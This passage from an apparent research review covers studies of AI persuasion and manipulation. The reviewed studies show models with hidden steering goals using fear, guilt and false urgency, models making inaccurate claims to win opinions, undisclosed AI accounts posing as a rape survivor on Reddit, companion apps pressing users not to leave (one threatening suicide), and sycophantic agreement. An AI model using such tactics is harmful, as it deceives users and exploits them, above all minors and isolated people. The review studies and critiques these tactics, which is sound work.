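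Claude's advantage over the human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 73% of the time before they had confidently kept a correct answer against its arguments, and 61% of the time afterward. A similar experience with a human partner made no difference. The participants learned to discount Claude under unusually good conditions, because they knew that their partner might be unhelpful and they knew some of the answers. The owner of the house by the river, by contrast, may buy insurance only once a year and not discover a mistake until the house floods.

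In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the human partners from the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people. Both models wrote longer messages than the humans and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this confident tone helps explain Claude's advantage.

### Persuasion by facts

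Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies by assigning one to each model at random. One strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Others came from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories or recasting an argument to suit the listener's moral values. For comparison, one prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Using facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Recasting arguments in moral terms and deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out a voter's own experiences before making their case, were both less effective than the simple instruction. Across all the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The additional claims may not have caused that change, since a prompt that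 produces more claims probably changes the conversation in other ways too. But Lin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their election experiments, in which models were much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web access to check over 466,000 of the claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, a conversation contained about 22 claims,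 of which 30% were inaccurate. This amounts to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones. Falsehoods can persuade people in other settings, though. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations of news headlines changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

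An argument built on facts is rational persuasion only if people can examine the facts, and nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. People can only judge whether the claims sound plausible, and language models are very good at writing plausible claims.

It is reasonable to trust sources such as doctors and newspapers when somebody has taken care to get the facts right. A developer who selects whichever replies shift people's views the most, and doesn't notice that accuracy is falling, has not taken that care, even if four accurate claims out of five might be an acceptable record for a political argument. On Klenk's account, such carelessness can amount to manipulation.

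Accurate facts can also mislead users if important ones are left out. An insurance assistant could make 22 true statements about policy A without mentioning flood coverage. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In an election, the opposing party usually supplies the facts that a leaflet leaves out, but nobody does this in a private chat.

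One-sidedness does less damage when people know about it. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments tested open advocacy that included some false claims. There would be a much stronger case for calling the same arguments manipulation if they came from an assistant that users believed to be impartial.

### Does personal information help?

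Cambridge Analytica promised to match its messages to each voter's personality. Language models make such matching easy because they can write a different message for every recipient. Studies disagree about how effective the matching is.

In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a person's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. Their seven small studies had 1,788 participants in total and tested messages that included consumer advertisements and political appeals. The same year, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write short political messages tailored to the demographics and politics of 8,587 people. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones.

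In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with this information and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. This result compares a personalised machine with a human, so it does not by itself show that personalisation works, although it is often cited as proof. Without the information, GPT-4 did not reliably outperform people. This suggests that personalisation helped, but a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4 would be stronger evidence.

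Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale in 2025 and tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the model's instructions. The others used personal data to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the opinion change, and no method added more than one point.

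Personalizing political arguments therefore makes them only slightly more persuasive. One reason may be that any chatbot already adapts to the user's objections, and a list of demographic details may not add much to that. The profiles in these studies also contained little compared with what a long-term user reveals, and none of the large political experiments tested an assistant with months of a user's confidences in its memory. An insurance seller would gain more from knowing that someone lies awake worrying about their children than from knowing that they are 45 and vote Conservative. *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that adapting arguments to a user's personal context strengthened an assistant's influence on decisions.

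### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

All these studies measured influence, whether or not it was manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure manipulation separately. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the United States and India.

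In the policy experiments, participants said how far they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, for instance a sleeping tablet that worked fast but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

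- **Explicit steering.** Participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues, and its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- **Flip cards.** Participants had no conversation. They turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

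Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to donate to a cause, back their investment plan or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the user's perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around them. They measured how often the model used these cues (propensity) separately from how much participants' beliefs and actions changed (efficacy).

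Propensity was measured only in the policy experiments, where 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering. Under non-explicit steering, the figure was 8.8%, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation even when nobody asked for it. Both figures are approximate because another language model counted the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

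### Odds ratios and what the experiments found

The study reports efficacy in odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. In the finance experiments, 502 people under explicit steering began on the opposite side from the model. Of these, 327 changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds of changing were 327/175, or about 1.87. Of 435 comparable people who saw flip cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of about 0.54. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

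(327/175) ÷ (153/282) ≈ 3.44

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the cards did equally well. The ratio here was 3.44. Of the people who talked with the model, 65% changed sides, compared with 35% of those who saw the cards. People who talked with the model were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to change sides, not 3.44 times. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities for rare events, but the two differ more for common ones. For example, an odds ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%.

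The table gives plain percentages, calculated from the study's counts. The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the other side.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
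| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The flip cards were biased too, so the first column shows the effect of one-sided written material, and the difference between it and the other columns shows what conversation adds. Conversation added a great deal in finance and less in policy, where the small difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the model under non-explicit steering did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening views people already held. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it follow its script closely. The health cards were also unusually effective, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

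The difference between the last two columns shows what manipulation adds. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of manipulative messages but made no significant difference to any outcome. In finance, it only strengthened preferences that participants already had. In health, it clearly increased the number of participants who changed sides. The number of manipulative messages is therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot changes minds, and a company that measured only changed minds could miss much of the manipulation.

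These findings do not rule out that manipulative cues work. Even under explicit steering, about 70% of the policy messages contained no such cues, and many of the rest presumably also contained ordinary arguments. The effects of different cues may also offset each other. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model may well start appealing to guilt because the user is already resisting, so the appeal need not be what made persuasion fail.

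Participants did not seem to mind the manipulation. In the policy experiments, they rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 with explicit steering and 4.25 without it. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a model tested on Americans will affect people elsewhere in the same way.

### Assistants with hidden aims

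*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), by Sabour and colleagues, covers a situation much like that of the insurance assistant with a secret commission. In the study, 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about purchases and about emotional matters such as resolving a conflict. One group had an assistant that tried to serve their interests. A second had an assistant with the hidden aim of steering them towards an option that was worse for them. A third had an assistant with the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

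In the financial decisions, the odds that a participant rated the worse option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the hidden-aim assistant as with the honest one, and 7.96 times as high when the assistant also had the tactics. For emotional decisions, the ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. If a fifth of people preferred the worse option after honest advice, a ratio of 5.24 would raise that to 57%. The tactics had no clear added effect, which fits the DeepMind results and means that an operator needs no expertise in psychology to steer its users. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the study was small and the choices were hypothetical. People may give in more easily when a choice has no real consequences for them.

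Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied ordinary requests for advice. Each of the 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data, and discussed it with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benign hidden aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. For the investing question, the harmful aim was to convince the user that putting more money into investments, even high-risk ones, is generally a good idea.

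Beliefs moved by almost 16 points out of 100 on average, but in both directions, so the median change was close to zero. People whose assistant had a harmful aim were more likely to shift towards the harmful belief, with an odds ratio of 2.01. Shen and colleagues describe this as being twice as likely to shift, which overstates the difference unless such shifts were rare. The only available ratings were taken immediately afterwards, so it is not known how long the changes lasted.

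Shen and colleagues also ran several automated tests for manipulation and deception on the transcripts. The scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a weak correlation of 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Language models asked directly to predict a participant's new rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Searching for manipulative sentences is still worthwhile, since manipulation can be wrong even when it fails, but a conversation with no obvious tricks may also have changed somebody's mind for the worse.

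### Suggestions from a writing assistant

An AI system can change what people think without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant suggested how to continue their sentences, and they could ignore every suggestion.

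Independent judges found that participants with a biased assistant wrote posts that leaned towards its side. This isn't very surprising, since accepting a suggestion is less work than composing a sentence. More importantly, the participants' own opinions had shifted in the same direction when they answered a survey afterwards without assistance.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues repeated the experiment on other topics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants didn't notice the bias or its effect on them, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect than receiving them while writing.

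That last comparison suggests that people were not simply learning new arguments. They may have inferred their opinions partly from what they had just written, or felt less inclined to question a sentence once it had become their own. Either way, this influence is harder to resist than a chatbot's advice. If a chatbot tells someone that policy A is excellent, they can ask who is saying so and why. They are less likely to ask this if they are writing to their spouse about insurance and accept the suggestion "A has a great reputation for paying claims", because they have then made the claim themselves.

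If an operator secretly and deliberately slants the suggestions, this is manipulation even under Susser and colleagues' definition. If the model favors one side only because of its training data, the user's opinion may shift in the same way, but this is manipulation only under definitions that don't require intent.

### Paid participants and the Reddit experiment

Nearly all the evidence above comes from paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political discussion outside a survey, so a 9-point effect in an experiment could amount to very little in a real campaign. The stakes were also low, usually a few dollars or nothing. Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may change their minds more readily when nothing depends on it, but researchers can't ethically test what happens when someone deep in debt relies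 on a dishonest assistant for months.

Most of these experiments are also better evidence of influence than of manipulation. A participant who moves 9 points after hearing good arguments has responded reasonably. The studies by Liu and by Sabour are more informative because the researchers knew which answer was wrong or which option was worse. But these studies also recorded participants' final answers or choices, not whether the system had bypassed their reasoning.

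Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid an artificial setting by experimenting on unaware users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) explains that users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

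Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to real people. The accounts did not disclose that the comments were AI-generated, although the forum's rules required it. According to the moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, the accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first used the recipient's earlier posts to estimate their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

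In a draft summary of their results, the researchers reported that personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so personal information again made hardly any difference. Comments from a model trained on the forum's successful arguments earned one 9% of the time. The researchers estimated that these rates were three to six times those of human commenters.

The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the human rate depends heavily on which comments are included. Many people comment on the forum to make a joke or add a detail, without seriously trying to change anyone's mind. Dönmez and Falenska analysed an older collection of the forum's political threads, in which only 7,254 of 864,890 comments (under 1%) counted as having changed a view. The Zurich researchers never published a full paper, so outsiders could not examine how they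 made the comparison. A delta also records what someone chose to say publicly that day, which may not reflect a lasting change of belief.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify the deception, and said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. The moderators replied that their members had come to debate with people and had not agreed to be experimented on. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's threads, without deceiving users. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

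Some of the comments would have been manipulative under almost any of the definitions in this report. A reader can judge an argument about sexual violence without knowing who wrote it, but a survivor's account carries weight because it happened to someone. The people who replied to that account had no way to discover that it was made up. Even the moderators learned of the experiment only after the last comment was posted.

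## Emotional pressure and the freedom to leave a conversation

Users of companion apps, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, are mostly deciding whether to stop talking. Many of these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they earn more when users stay longer and come back more often.

A user can close the app at any time, but someone who has grown attached to a chatbot may find it hard to leave, especially if it replies to a goodbye by asking them to stay.

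### How attachment forms

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps by signing up, trying the free version and then subscribing. They recorded 171 instances of design that made the software seem human. Characters claimed a connection with the user almost from the start. Replika shows its character in a furnished room and keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level that rises as the user does more in the app. Paradot told users that the character was forming memories of them, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to view those memories.

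Users often describe a chatbot's memory as proof of affection. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. One said that when her companion mentioned a small detail from days earlier, she felt that it genuinely cared about her. Companions also encouraged people to reveal more, for example by ending each message with another question. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who confided their problems, received support and then came to depend on the chatbot for it.

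A randomised trial can establish what causes attachment, which interviews can't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. Compared with the colder versions, they made users 6 points sadder when conversations ended and made them feel 10 points better understood, on 100-point scales. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it, so memory may matter less than the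 interviews suggest, at least in the first month.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a farewell such as "gtg". Among some of the longest conversations, more than half did. A user who says goodbye, unlike one who just closes the window, gives the app a chance to respond.

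The researchers then tested six real apps, using GPT-4o to play the users. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and checked them for six manipulative tactics.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies did.

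The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last two columns come from experiments described below.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages users then sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 0.2 | 46 |
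| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
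| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these replies are fairly innocent. A host might well say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, and it seems harsh to call that manipulation. But at least 24% of the five apps' replies used a different tactic, and 5% used the language of restraint.

The audit doesn't show whether these replies came from a company's instructions, training on engagement, or imitation of romantic fiction. The result for Flourish suggests that companies can avoid such replies.

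### How much longer people stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with "Jessie", an AI companion running on GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

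After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five tactics increased both figures. Appeals to the fear of missing out had the strongest effect, with people staying for 98 seconds, 82 seconds longer than after a plain goodbye, and sending 3.6 messages. The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye.

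In the researchers' analysis, curiosity helped explain the extra engagement when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The result for guilt may not apply to real companion apps, since few people feel responsible for a chatbot they have known for only 15 minutes.

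The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively. Even when Jessie had "grabbed" them by the arm, 44% replied politely, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. Many seem to have tried to leave the chatbot tactfully, as they would leave a person.

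In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the hint of something more to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. However, the increase in curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds in the analysis. If the total effect was close to the earlier 82 seconds, most of it remains unexplained. One reason may be that "I want to say one more thing" is unfinished, so people ask what the thing is and then spend time reading the answer.

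These participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who needs to sleep or pick up a child from school might ignore the same message, but a person who has talked with a companion every night for a year might find it much harder to resist.

### What the tactics cost the company

De Freitas and colleagues then asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them one of the replies. Emotional neglect and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others, and more inclined to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Pressure to respond also increased the wish to quit and warn others, but less strongly.

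Hinting that there was more to say had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The most effective tactic therefore did the company the least harm. If companies respond only to complaints and cancellations, they may drop the crude tactics and keep this one. Reading an invented exchange is very different from using an app, though, and a user who is attached to the chatbot might find "I need you" touching rather than offensive.

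### Leaving an established relationship

Rauh and colleagues told each of the five apps they studied that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Most expressed sadness or asked why. Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. These were single replies to new users.

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had been in their relationships with AI companions for more than a year. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. When a woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person,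 but the threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another such relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The term describes the effect well, but their interviews don't establish that a company planned any particular message. A user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill person in a book, so the model may have been playing that part. The study also can't show how common such experiences are, because it relied on 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts about these relationships.

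*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in the role of companions while simulated users tried to draw them into harmful behaviour, including manipulation, control and encouraging self-harm. On average, the models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven, partly because seven replies offer more chances to go wrong. The variation between models gives some idea of how much developers can do to prevent this behaviour. In the seven-reply conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved harmfully 5.4% of the time and Qwen3-32B 57.9%.

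### Loneliness and dependence

Companion apps do help some people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a study, also led by De Freitas, in which talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person, largely because users felt heard.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with the games. Four weeks later, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

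Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health after four weeks. People rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that can lead to dependence. This is at most an early sign of dependence, since sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model.

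Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so being unhappy and having little company may have led people to use the chatbots more. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many users can leave.

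Relief and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) mentions research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A company that asked only whether its users felt less lonely would count these users as a success.

### Is a user who wants to stay unfree?

Suppose someone talks with an AI companion for three hours every evening and says they want to. On the narrow view of freedom, they have lost none, because they can close the app at any time. Attachment alone is no reason to think otherwise, since people who love their friends also find it hard to leave a party, and we don't call them unfree.

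Frankfurt's test is whether the user wants to be moved by this desire. Someone who is glad to have a companion passes, while someone who stays up until two talking, no longer enjoys it much and wishes they could stop is closer to his example of the addict. If the results on wanting and liking hold up over longer periods, more users may drift from the first group into the second.

Under Christman's approach, the question is whether the user would have resisted the attachment if they had understood how it formed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants partly understood this. She suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt that the companion might need her company more than she needed it. Disclosure may therefore do little for someone already attached. It would probably help more at the beginning, when the user has less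 to lose by leaving.

Pettit's account explains what is wrong with a plea such as "I need you". The user can still leave, but the message implies that leaving will hurt someone. There is no good evidence that closing a companion app hurts the chatbot, so the plea attaches a false penalty to leaving. On Pettit's view, users who believe the plea are less free. Users who don't believe it but stay out of politeness are a harder case. Most of them have said they want to go but stay anyway, which fits Noggle's description of pressure that leads people to act against their own judgement. The lost time is trivial if it is a minute, but not if it is an hour every night.

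Dependence also gives the company power over the user. Someone unhappy with a search engine can switch to another, but a user attached to a companion usually can't take it to a competitor. The company can change the companion's personality, raise its price or shut it down. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. In Pettit's terms, attached users are more exposed to domination than casual ones, even if every message they receive is kind.

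An attached user who wants to stay may still be choosing freely. The case that they are not is strong if the app has misled them about what would happen if they left, or if they stay even though, on reflection, they would rather leave, but it is weak if they know what they are using, enjoy it and have other people to turn to.

### Why minors and isolated adults are more exposed

Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. About a third had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person.

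Teenagers are still learning how relationships work, so a 14-year-old may take "why are you with a person and not me?" as proof of love, where an adult who has had a jealous partner may recognise a warning sign. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that adolescents may be developmentally more vulnerable to emotional influence. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments and those of Kirk and colleagues included only adults, so we can't tell from them how much stronger the effects are in minors.

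Isolated adults may find it harder to leave a conversation with an AI companion, partly because they may have no other plans for the evening and no friends who would notice if they stayed online. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which lonely people turned to companions, and continued use could then distance them further from others. But it also cites evidence that structured mental health programmes using chatbots help lonelier people most. Keeping isolated adults away from companions altogether could therefore deprive the people with the most to gain.

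### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners or therapists, and talk with them or with characters other people have made. The company became a symbol of the dangers of companion apps because of what allegedly happened to some of its youngest users.

Rauh and colleagues mention the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in which a Character.AI chatbot allegedly played a key role. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), private lawsuits allege that the company's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and US states and foreign regulators have opened investigations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* adds allegations that chatbots encouraged inappropriate sexual conversations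 with minors. The farewell audit found manipulative replies on the platform, but it can't confirm these allegations, because asking an adult to stay a little longer is very different from driving a child to suicide.

In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called this an extraordinary step that was in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies. In 2026 it announced further measures for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

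The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and set out to sell its assets. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale covered users' private conversations with their companions from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also covered location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. Some children had told "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

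The initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. According to Hong, the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information. They asked the court at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. California's attorney general said that the company had promised users it would not sell their data.

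On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The company denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no under-18s' accounts or data would be transferred.

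This partly meets the states' objection. But the states had also asked for protection for chats that users wrote as minors, and the announcement doesn't make clear what happens to those chats if the user has since turned 18. Adults' private chats will go to the new owner in any case. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

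## Flattery and the surrender of judgement

The owner of the house by the river could end up with policy A even if no insurer paid a commission. Suppose the owner tells the assistant that A looks good because a neighbour has it. The assistant agrees and lists A's strengths, because training on users' ratings has made it more likely to agree. The owner is now surer of a choice that leaves the house uninsured against floods.

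One such answer does little harm if the homeowner also asks a broker or a sceptical sister. But a homeowner who mistakes the assistant's agreement for an independent opinion has less reason to ask anyone else, and may bring the next question straight back to the assistant. If this becomes a habit, they hear less and less from the people who would have told them they were wrong.

### How agreement turns into certainty

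An assistant can make people overconfident without writing anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in selecting evidence. The assistant offers examples that fit what the user already thinks instead of a fair sample of what is true.

Suppose a user is 50% sure that a colleague is working against them. About 60% of their encounters would look unfriendly if the colleague were hostile, compared with 40% if the colleague were merely busy. Each unfriendly encounter should therefore multiply the odds of hostility by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each friendly one should divide them by 1.5. But the assistant brings up only the unfriendly ones. After five of these, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the user is 88% sure. After ten, they are 98% sure. The arithmetic is correct and every encounter happened, but the user would have become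 just as sure about a colleague who was merely busy.

A user who knew exactly how the assistant chose its examples would learn nothing from them and stay at 50%. A general warning is less effective. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly logical users talking with a sycophantic chatbot. Users who suspected flattery, but didn't know how much to expect, became certain of something false much less often than those who suspected nothing. But they still generally did so more often than users of a chatbot whose mistakes were unrelated to their views.

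### Advice about real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because choosing sides at random would give about the same result.

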